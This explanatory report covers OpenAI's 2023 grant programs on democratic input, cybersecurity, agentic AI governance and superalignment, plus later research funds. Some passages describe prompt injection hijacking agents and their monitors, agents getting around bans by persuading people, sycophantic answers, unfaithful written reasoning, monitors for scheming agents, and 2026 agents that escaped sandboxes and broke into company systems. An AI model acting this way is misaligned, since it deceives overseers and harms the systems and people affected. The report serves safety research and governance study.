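# OpenAI's 2023 grants for research on agentic AI, and its other outside research grants

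## The first two programs: public input and cybersecurity, May and June 2023

In December 2023 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for outside research on agentic AI systems, which can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. This was one of four grant programs OpenAI opened between May and December that year. The May program paid for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. A fund for defensive cybersecurity followed in June, and in December OpenAI also opened a larger program on aligning AI systems smarter than people.

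OpenAI at that time was a nonprofit that controlled a company. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., had the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and the company built the models and sold access to them. An outside research grant is money that an organization gives to people it does not employ. Applicants propose projects, the funder chooses which to support, and the recipients do the work and usually publish their findings. OpenAI could also pay in credits for its API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send requests to a model and receive answers. OpenAI charges for API use. Credits are prepaid use, so they can save a research team a large bill, but the team cannot use them to pay salaries or survey participants.

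### Democratic Inputs to AI

The idea for the May program goes back to a meeting earlier that month, which the TIME reporter Billy Perrigo describes in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*. Colin Megill met seven OpenAI employees, including the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who wanted his help. Megill had co-founded Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements on a policy question and vote on one another's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told Perrigo that AI "can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences."

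OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the call for applications dated May 25, announced ten grants of $100,000 each from the company's nonprofit. Each team had to build a prototype of a process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, try it on at least 500 people, publish a report by October 20 and release its code under an open-source license. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and then reaches a decision by a transparent method. Applicants could choose from a list of questions, such as how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, or when it may give medical, financial or legal advice. All the questions concerned model behavior, so that OpenAI could test a recommendation by comparing a changed model with an unchanged one. The company wrote that progress in the method mattered more than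 the answers, and that the results would not bind it, at least for now.

OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and accepted about one in a hundred. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the winners. OpenAI acknowledged in its closing report, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), that far more than ten teams were good enough. The winners came from 12 countries and from fields as different as journalism and machine learning. OpenAI gave them hands-on guidance as well as money, and encouraged them to document their methods in a common format so that teams could use one another's prototypes. In September they presented their work to one another, to OpenAI staff, and to researchers from universities and other AI laboratories. According to the transcript in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), a speaker at this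 demo day credited Miles Brundage, then head of policy research, with championing the program when it was only an idea.

For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (2024), Moats and Ganguly read the teams' reports and questioned members of about half the teams. They found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis. They attributed this to the call, in which OpenAI asked for methods that scale and sketched a Polis-like system as an example.

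| Project | Team | What it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | University of Washington | Judgments on specific cases in place of general principles |
| Collective Dialogues | Remesh | Policy guidelines drawn from large online dialogues |
| Deliberation at Scale | Common Ground, now Dembrane | Small-group video calls with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Meaning Alignment Institute | Chatbot interviews that draw out people's values |
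| Aligned | Energize AI | Crowd ratings of guidelines, on the model of Twitter's Community Notes |
| Generative Social Choice | Harvard | A short list of statements that represents a population |
| Inclusive.AI | University of Illinois | Voting methods for underserved groups |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Rappler | Focus groups with AI moderators online and human ones in person |
| Ubuntu-AI | University of Michigan | Payment for African artists whose work trains models |
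| Recursive Public | vTaiwan and Chatham House | AI grouping of statements between rounds of discussion |

The Collective Dialogues team wanted policies that people on opposite sides of a political divide would both accept. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describe a process in five steps:

1. A sample of 250 to 300 people, matched to the US population, reads background material on an issue, answers open questions in writing and votes on other people's answers. Nobody can vote on hundreds of answers, so a statistical model estimates the missing votes.
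2. Software ranks each answer by its support in the demographic group that likes it least. An answer with the backing of 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans would score 30, and one with 60% of each would score 60 and rank higher. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, turns the top answers into draft clauses, and the organizers choose which to keep.
3. Experts, such as doctors, revise the draft.
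4. A new sample of 250 to 300 people criticizes it, and the organizers revise it again.
5. About 1,000 further people vote on each clause and on the whole.

The team ran this three times, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each run took about two weeks and cost roughly $9,500 to $12,000 for recruiting participants, not counting the team's own labor. A citizens' assembly, in which a representative panel studies an issue and makes recommendations, can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. At the demo day the team had said it could not tell whether its early success came from the method or from an uncontroversial subject, and it picked vaccines partly to find out. Overall support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 81% for those on war and 78% for those on vaccines. Each set had the support of at least 72% of Democrats, 72% of Independents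 and 72% of Republicans.

That is good evidence that Americans of both parties can agree on some rules for AI assistants, but weaker evidence that the method settles disputes. Participants read an explanation of how the text was produced, then judged the finished version with no rival to compare it with. The ranking also filters out points that divide people. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the process does not directly handle cases where someone must decide and no consensus exists. The results are also not specific enough for engineers to apply directly. Under one clause, an assistant should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies when the two conflict, but the clause does not cover what to do when the journals disagree with each other.

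The Harvard team instead tried to represent disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) studied how to reduce the free-text opinions of *n* people to a "slate" of *k* statements that gives each viewpoint its fair share of the statements. Their standard, balanced justified representation, matches every person to one statement on the slate, with about *n/k* people to each. The slate fails if some group of at least *n/k* people could name a statement that all of them rate at or above a certain level, while each of them is matched to a statement that they rate below it. For example, if two of three people share one view and the third holds another, a slate with one statement for the pair and two for the third person would pass an older test, because everyone approves of at least one statement. It fails the Harvard test because each statement is matched to one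 person, so one of the pair gets a statement that they reject.

The Harvard method uses a language model to write new statements and to predict how each person would rate them, whereas earlier work could choose only among statements that participants had already written. In the pilot, 100 US residents gave their opinions on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The team wanted five statements, so each had to represent 20 people. The algorithm looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and repeats this with the remaining 80. The five statements raised concerns about privacy, user control and truthfulness. In a new sample of 100 people, 93 said the set captured their view "mostly" or "perfectly".

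Fish and colleagues proved that this procedure always meets their standard, but the proof assumes that the language model answers every query perfectly. In a later version of the paper, which used a 2024 survey on abortion, the model's predictions differed from people's real ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. In a 2025 sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia called the original implementation largely a proof of concept. They assumed approximate answers instead of perfect ones and proved a weaker guarantee that degrades gradually as the model's errors grow. They also let the user cap the slate's total length in words. Their system beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and a Polis discussion. Of the ten projects, this one led to the most clearly traceable further research, though none of that research shows an AI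 company using the work to set a rule.

Unlike the other projects, Case Law for AI Policy did not use general principles. Its researchers asked legal experts which details would change the right answer to a user's question. For example, if someone asks how to get rid of a guest who won't leave their apartment, the answer depends on which state they live in and whether the guest has hit them. An AI system then generates variations on the case, and participants judge which kind of response suits each one. These judgments serve as precedents. Moats and Ganguly thought this was a useful corrective, because it is not clear from a principle alone how to apply it or what to do when it conflicts with another. One team told them that OpenAI preferred to receive principles.

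In its January 2024 report, OpenAI drew lessons from all ten projects. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, which makes it hard to rely on a single consultation when deciding how a model should behave. The report gives no figures for the size of these changes. Most teams struggled to recruit people with poor internet access, and some noticed that the participants they found online were more optimistic about AI, and more enthusiastic about the behavior of AI models, than others. In the Philippines, Rappler found that speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper worked poorly with Tagalog and other local languages. In every session, the Collective Dialogues team met a small group who opposed any restriction on what an assistant may answer, and majority voting overrode them. Some participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy at all. Two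 teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

### The Collective Alignment team

A million dollars was a small sum for the question OpenAI had posed. A single grant would not have paid for one citizens' assembly at the prices Konya and colleagues quote. OpenAI was also free to ignore the teams' findings. Moats and Ganguly report that Marci Harris, of the civic technology group POPVOX, called exercises with nothing at stake "market research". Most of the team members they spoke to were happy with the program and said OpenAI had not tried to steer their work. But many had the impression that the company took little interest in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan.

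Despite such doubts, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team on January 16, 2024, which Reuters' *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024) described as a continuation of the grant program. The team was to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in OpenAI's models, and to run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. It had two members, the researcher Tyna Eloundou and the product manager Teddy Lee. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* put the question in its title to them. Eloundou granted that many would call the goal a "moonshot", and Lee compared it to democracy, a continual effort that nobody finishes. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) discusses the grants alongside similar experiments at Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

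The team's work since then has centered on the Model Spec, the document that defines how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), which announced a major revision, mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), with Eloundou among the core contributors, gave a fuller account. About 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

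People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also released the data.

The 80% figure measures only agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The participants never judged the Spec directly, and OpenAI did not ask them afterward whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The exercise was also less democratic, by OpenAI's own May 2023 definition, than the experiments it grew from, because the participants did not deliberate with one another or decide anything.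 Still, public input changed the text that OpenAI uses to shape its models, which is more than the 2023 grants had promised. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

### The Cybersecurity Grant Program

The June program was a more conventional research fund, and it has lasted longer. OpenAI set aside $1 million and offered it in units of $10,000, as cash, API credits or some equivalent. It considered applications as they arrived, with no deadline. It wanted practical tools for people who defend computer systems, such as software that finds and patches security flaws or helps programmers move old code into safer languages. It would not consider offensive projects. OpenAI reasoned that defenders are at a disadvantage because attackers need to succeed only once, and that AI might shift the balance if defenders got it first.

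A year later, OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) described eight of the funded projects. David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, was developing defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Mithril Security built open-source tools for running a model inside a sealed part of a computer, intended to keep even the provider's administrators from seeing a customer's data. Two projects dealt with AI agents. A group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, studied agents that respond on their own to network intruders, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were automating "red-teaming", in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had to read its ban on offensive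 work loosely to fund the MIT project, because a tool that probes its owner's system for weaknesses can also be used on other people's systems.

OpenAI had received over 600 applications by June 2024. According to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), it had reviewed more than a thousand by March 2025 and funded 28 projects, which is fewer than 3% of applications. OpenAI's undated *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* refers to thousands of applications in earlier rounds. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 update gives the size of any award. If the 28 projects had used up the original fund, the average award would have been about $36,000. In March 2025 OpenAI also added priorities, including the resilience of AI agents against sophisticated attacks, and introduced "microgrants" in API credits for quick experiments.

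On February 5, 2026, the program changed direction. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its new model GPT-5.3-Codex. The scheme checks users' identity and trustworthiness before giving them fuller use of OpenAI's models for risky security work. The difficulty is that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from its owner or from an attacker, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains. The company also committed $10 million in API credits through the grant program. In a notice reproduced in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, it wrote that the program would now focus on large-scale deployment of its models for cyber defense.

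The new sum is nominally ten times the old fund, but the two are hard to compare because the new credits buy only the use of OpenAI's models, while the 2023 money could pay a doctoral student. OpenAI now asks for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, which favors established security firms over a university laboratory with a new idea. The initial recipients listed in TokenFeed's *OpenAI wants AI to protect the internet it's also disrupting* fit that description. Socket and Semgrep work on the security of the software components that programs borrow from elsewhere, and Calif and Trail of Bits pair AI models with human vulnerability researchers.

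## The agentic AI grants of December 2023

On December 14, 2023, OpenAI invited proposals for research on agentic AI systems, or agents for short. The program grew out of a white paper by 16 OpenAI employees, many of them from the policy research team. Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, who would soon form the Collective Alignment team, were among the authors. The white paper proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and lists open questions about how to put each one into effect. The grants were meant to fund research on those questions.

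### The white paper

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses "agenticness" to mean how far a system can achieve complex goals in complex surroundings, adapting as it goes and needing little direct supervision. For example, a user might ask an agent for help baking a chocolate cake tonight, and the agent would work out the ingredients, find shops that sell them, and order them for delivery along with a printed recipe.

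Agenticness has four components. Goal complexity is how hard a system's goals would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A system that answers questions about both law and programming rates higher than one that only sorts questions into those two subjects. Environmental complexity concerns the settings in which a system succeeds. A system that plays every board game expertly rates higher than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well a system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff, for example, do this better than an automated system with fixed rules. Independent execution is how far a system can work reliably without human help. For example, some cars can drive themselves under certain conditions.

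The authors treated agenticness as a matter of degree, with no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They also distinguished it from consciousness and self-motivation. Agents were still weak at the time. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) described an agent whose goal was to optimize its own code. It created a new agent and gave it the same instructions. The new agent did the same, and no agent in the chain did any work.

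Three parties influence what an agent does. The model developer makes the underlying model. The system deployer builds and runs the product that uses the model, which includes connecting the model to tools and designing the interface. The user starts the agent and sets its goal. A company can hold two roles or share a role with another company. For a scheduling assistant that runs on GPT-4, OpenAI would be the model developer, OpenAI and the maker of the app would both be system deployers, and the customer would be the user.

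Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable. The system deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let an unreliable system spend money, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each of them could have prevented the loss, so each can blame the others, and perhaps nobody fixes the problem.

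The authors want at least one human or legal entity to answer for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They propose that society agree on a baseline of good practice for each party. After an accident, people could then ask who had fallen short of it, and regulators, insurers and courts could all use it. In his later talk, Shavit cited a real dispute in which an Air Canada chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, but the judge rejected that defense.

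However, the baseline alone does not settle who pays if every party follows it and the agent still causes harm. The paper mentions a more radical idea from other scholars, legal personhood for agents combined with mandatory insurance, but makes no strong recommendation about how to structure accountability.

### The seven practices

Developers already used many of the practices in some form, and Shavit said that none of them should surprise anyone who builds AI systems. The details were difficult, and the white paper's lists of open questions have 36 entries. OpenAI's call for proposals, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), reduced these to a few questions for each practice.

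Before anyone relies on an agent, the system deployer or the user should test whether it suits the task. Long tasks make this hard because small errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time. An agent that can correct its own mistakes would do better.

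One remedy is to test each kind of subtask separately. An early deployer building an agent to troubleshoot problems with Amazon's cloud service tested information gathering, calculations and reasoning this way. But an agent that does well on each subtask may still fail to chain them together. Shavit and colleagues could suggest little better than testing the whole system in conditions as close as possible to real use. OpenAI asked applicants how to tell whether an agent suits a given use and how to establish that it meets a reliability threshold, particularly in critical domains.

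Some actions are too risky to leave to an agent even after good test results. The system deployer can require the user's approval for some of them, such as large, irreversible payments, and block others, such as controlling weapons. The deployer can also make an agent stop at intervals until a person reauthorizes it. But people who must approve many actions quickly may start to approve everything. A capable agent might also get around a ban, for example by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" suggests confining agents to monitored channels and to sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what software can reach, but expresses doubt that existing sandboxes would hold highly capable agents. OpenAI wanted grant research on when an action should require explicit approval and how to give users enough context to make a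 real decision.

Setting an agent's default behaviors is mainly the model developer's job. Users do not want to describe themselves at length to get help with a cake, so the agent needs common-sense assumptions, such as that people would rather not spend money. It can also favor the least disruptive way of reaching a goal and ask the user when the goal is unclear, but asking too often is tiresome and may lead it to collect private information. Knowing the user better does not guarantee good behavior either, since researchers had found that some models tailor their answers to what a user seems to believe, at the expense of the truth. OpenAI posed a very broad question on this practice, asking which behaviors and assumptions agents should have by default.

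Users can catch mistakes sooner if they can see what an agent is doing and why. Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, and the system deployer can show users this text along with a log of the agent's actions. But early studies had found that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write down, so the text may give users a false sense of security. An agent may also produce thousands of words for a single action, more than a person can follow. Asking the agent to justify itself afterward does not solve the problem, because the model is likely to make up an explanation. OpenAI sought ways to make the visible reasoning faithful to the logic the agent used, and to help users spot mistakes.

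A second AI system can check the parts of an agent's work that people have no time to read. Shavit thought this automatic monitoring was in many ways the most promising of the seven practices. But using the same model as both agent and monitor may double the running cost, and competition would tempt deployers to cut back. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss misbehavior by a larger agent. A prompt injection that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text. When an audience member suggested letting users pick a monitor from a rival company, Shavit called it "a really good idea". The white paper also warns that monitoring could expose users' private data or help authoritarian governments control people. OpenAI asked how to make monitors reliable and resistant to attack, which failures they should look for, and when human oversight is still necessary.

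Shavit and colleagues describe a practice they call attributability, which would let people harmed by somebody else's agent find out whom to hold responsible. They suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that leads back to its user. Many agents could remain anonymous, but a third party could demand identification before a financial transaction. Criminals would have strong reasons to forge identifiers. The scheme also does little for people who never had a chance to ask for an identifier, such as the victims of a hacker who used an agent to develop an attack. OpenAI asked how to make identity verification, or some other method of attribution, work robustly in practice.

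Finally, a user should always be able to turn an agent off, along with any further agents it has started. Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If it is scheduling a meeting for five people and stops after two invitations, two people will expect a meeting that may not happen. The agent could set up a script in advance to notify them. More complicated tasks might need another agent to clean up, and some actions cannot be undone. Shavit argued that agents should avoid irreversible actions unless their service is so important that people have decided never to shut them off, in which case they would need to be much more reliable.

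If the user cannot or will not stop an agent, the system deployer or the data center operator could do so. They would need to know roughly what the agent is doing, which may threaten users' privacy. OpenAI asked applicants the narrower question of how to preserve a graceful fallback when someone interrupts an agent, including in the middle of a sequence of actions.

### What the call offered

OpenAI also invited research on the indirect effects of agents:

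- job losses and other economic impacts
- adoption races, in which companies start using agents before checking them properly because they fear that competitors already have
- over-reliance, particularly where the stakes are high
- shifts in the balance between attack and defense, for instance if agents automate cyberattacks more easily than the response to them
- correlated failures, in which many agents fail at once or in the same way

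The white paper illustrates the last of these with a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time. A small staff can handle those cases, but if every chatbot fails at once, lending stops.

Each grant was worth $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the scope of the proposal, and funded a project of three to eight months. OpenAI said it might also provide API credits, ChatGPT Plus subscriptions or other services. Researchers had just over five weeks, including the winter holidays, to apply by January 20, 2024. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants on February 9, pending compliance checks. It did not state a total budget or number of awards in the call.

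Anyone could apply, but OpenAI particularly welcomed academic, nonprofit and independent researchers, and it would not fund commercial products. It would judge each proposal on how well it could produce actionable research, considering its relevance and methods, the applicants' background and skills, and the proposal's fit with OpenAI's mission. It was most interested in solutions that could influence the development of agents soon, for example within 12 months.

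That preference suited engineers better than lawyers. The white paper starts from the problem of who should be held responsible for harm, but none of the questions listed in the call were about how to divide responsibility among model developers, system deployers and users. Applicants could still propose other questions about governing agents.

### The missing list of recipients

OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of recipients, and without a confirmed grantee, there is no study from which to judge what the program achieved. However, in his talk, posted on April 26, 2024, Shavit said that OpenAI had allocated "a whole bunch of large grants" and that he was looking forward to the results. He said his colleague "Rosie", presumably his co-author Rosie Campbell, had led the program. Recipients may have credited the money in acknowledgments or CVs that are hard to find.

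If OpenAI paid for the agent research in 2024, the money probably came from the company rather than its nonprofit. The nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports $7,610,333 in grants, none of it to individuals or to recipients abroad. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a profile of OpenAI as a funder, reproduces 22 grants that add up to exactly that total, and none of their listed purposes mentions agents. The previous year's entries do identify several Democratic Inputs grants by that program's name.

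At least one other funder, Meridian Prime, recommended the white paper as reading on giving agents secure identities, in its December 2024 call for research proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024). The tax return shows that OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million that year to Meridian Prime for its AI Safety Fund.

### Take-up of the practices

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether companies follow the practices. It covers 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so a company may do more than they could document. The Index has no category that closely matches default behaviors. The table gives the nearest measures for the other six practices.

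| Practice | What the Index found among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Suitability for the task | 4 have published safety evaluations of the agent itself, beyond those of the underlying model |
| Limits and approvals | 3 coding agents ask before sensitive operations such as file edits; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
| Legibility | 10 show detailed traces of their actions and reasoning; 6 show only summaries of the reasoning |
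| Automatic monitoring | 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit |
| Attributability | 7 publish stable technical details by which websites can recognize them |
| Interruptibility | 20 have a documented way to pause or stop the agent |

The basic off switch is the most widely documented of these measures, though some business platforms can only stop all their agents at once. Published evaluations are much rarer. Developers of 25 of the agents disclose no internal safety results, while nine agents have public scores on capability tests. The monitoring figure is an imperfect match, because letting customers track usage is different from having a second AI system check the agent's work.

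There has been some technical progress on attributability. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents that adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which lets a website confirm where a request came from. But the signature identifies the product, while the white paper's aim was a trail to the responsible user. Six other agents disguise their traffic as an ordinary person's browsing. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself.

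The problem of shared blame also remains. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets businesses build agents on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents, and that its customers cannot inspect the underlying model. These findings don't show that the white paper changed what companies do, since many of the practices were already in use when it appeared.

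Only nine of the 30 agents have documented sandboxing or similar isolation. The white paper included questions about how to adapt sandboxes to agents and how to test one without risking an escape, but OpenAI left them out of the grant call. In 2026, agents from several leading developers left their test environments and broke into real companies' systems.

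## The Superalignment Fast Grants and OpenAI's research grants since

On December 14, 2023, the day it invited proposals on agentic AI, OpenAI announced a much larger program, the Superalignment Fast Grants. Its partner in the program was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI had formed its Superalignment team that July to work on aligning AI systems smarter than people.

Through the Superalignment Fast Grants, OpenAI offered academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers $100,000 to $2 million each, from a total of $10 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. A student could therefore receive more than the largest agentic AI grant. OpenAI kept the application simple and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, February 18, 2024. Applicants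 needed no experience in alignment, because OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field.

OpenAI had changed the plan only days before. Collin Burns, a member of the team, had told machine learning researchers in a talk that OpenAI would offer $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for work that built on the team's first paper. According to a note on the transcript of his talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI then moved the prize money into the grants.

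How much Schmidt paid is unclear. OpenAI mentioned only a partnership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a team member who helped set up the program, thanked Schmidt "for the support" in *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2023) but gave no figure. A claim circulated online that at least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy, which may be true, but neither source confirms it.

### What the team wanted to learn

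In 2023 OpenAI aligned its models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the kind of answer they prefer. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a superhuman system wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether it was safe to run.

The first research direction, weak-to-strong generalization, concerns what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. The team had no superhuman system to test, so it used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. The experiment that Burns described had three steps:

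1. The researchers trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on a language task with correct answers. Its accuracy was a little over 60%.
2. They trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including its mistakes.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-4 on the correct answers, to estimate the best it could do.

GPT-4 did significantly better than the small model that taught it, so it hadn't only copied its teacher's mistakes, but it still did clearly worse than the copy trained on correct answers. The pattern held across 22 tasks. The researchers then changed the training to encourage GPT-4 to make confident predictions, even where it disagreed with its teacher. This helped on about three quarters of the tasks, and GPT-4 could exceed 80% accuracy with a teacher that was about 60% accurate.

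These results were encouraging, but the tasks were simple. The method worked less well for training reward models, which score a model's answers in RLHF, and Burns thought this case arguably mattered more. The comparison with superhuman AI is also imperfect. As OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* points out, future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors.

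An audience member pointed out that the researchers could measure GPT-4's accuracy because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have. Burns had no complete solution. One idea was to check whether the same training labels could lead a model to several very different sets of predictions. If so, people should probably not trust the result.

The second direction, interpretability, studies what happens inside a model. OpenAI asked whether researchers could use it to build a lie detector for AI. The third, scalable oversight, uses AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. For example, one system might point a human reviewer to the most suspicious passages in the million lines of code. This is close to the white paper's automatic monitoring. Both calls also invited work on the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning.

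### The end of the Superalignment team

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, later wrote on X that the program had funded 50 of about 2,700 applications with a total of just under $10 million. The average grant was therefore a little under $200,000, near the bottom of the advertised range. OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of the projects, so their results are hard to trace.

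OpenAI planned to give applicants its decisions by mid-March 2024. Sutskever announced his departure in May, and Leike resigned a couple of days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. On May 17, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold it into its broader research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

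OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The team lasted ten months, and its successor, the Mission Alignment team, lasted 16 before OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026.

The group best placed to use the grantees' findings broke up before a one-year fellowship could finish, though this doesn't mean the grantees lost their money. OpenAI does not seem to have held a second round. In September 2025, the program's page still showed the February 2024 deadline.

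### The AI Safety Fund

OpenAI has continued to pay for outside research, but on a wider range of subjects and often through funds that other organizations run. The table covers the main programs except the Cybersecurity Grant Program, which turned to large-scale cyber defense in 2026.

| Program | Announced | OpenAI's commitment | Applications and awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Late 2023 | At least $1 million, from the nonprofit | 11 grants from over 100 proposals in the 2025 round |
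| NextGenAI | March 2025 | $50 million, partly in computing and API credits | 15 partner institutions |
| AI and mental health | December 2025 | Up to $2 million, from the company | Over 1,000 applications; OpenAI's announcement gives no number of awards |
| The Alignment Project | OpenAI joined in February 2026 | $7.5 million | 60 grants from over 800 applications in the first round |
| Industrial policy | April 2026; awards in August | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in API credits | 14 grants from over 400 applicants |
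| AI and teen development | September 2026 | $5 million, from the company | Decisions due by November 13, 2026 |

The AI Safety Fund received more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences. The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first.

In its December 2024 call on agents, Meridian Prime offered up to $500,000 for projects of a year or less, five times the maximum of OpenAI's agentic AI grants. Besides agent identities, the call covered ways to detect tampering and agents going outside safe limits. It was also open to proposals on authenticating AI-generated media. Applicants could criticize the companies behind the fund and remain eligible.

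The fund chose 11 projects from this call and others on biosecurity and cybersecurity. They shared more than $5 million, or over $450,000 each on average, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. At least five concern agents:

- Apollo Research is building monitors to catch agents that scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The monitors are "black box", meaning that they rely on an agent's visible behavior and not on the model's inner workings.
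- The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on the oversight of networks of many agents.
- The University of Toronto is studying whether penalties can regulate groups of agents.
- SecureBio is testing how well agents carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.

Apollo's project directly addresses one of the white paper's problems, how to make automatic monitoring reliable. This round, which had larger awards and a public list of recipients, is the closest thing to a successor to the agentic AI grants, although OpenAI was only one of its funders.

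The fund has since become less independent of the companies. The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over managing the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security.

### Universities and mental health

NextGenAI, which OpenAI launched in March 2025, is a consortium of research institutions that includes Harvard, MIT and Oxford. At $50 million, it is five times the size of the Superalignment Fast Grants, but it mainly supports the use of AI in research and education, not work on the risks of AI. OpenAI has also begun giving ChatGPT directly to researchers. In November 2026, it announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would extend free access to as many as 200,000 of them. OpenAI calls these subscriptions "grants", but in the next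 round eligible applicants get them first come, first served, without competing on the merit of a project.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, before it opened its mental health grant program. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The company funds and runs the mental health program, according to OpenAI's *AI and Mental Health Grant Program* (2025).

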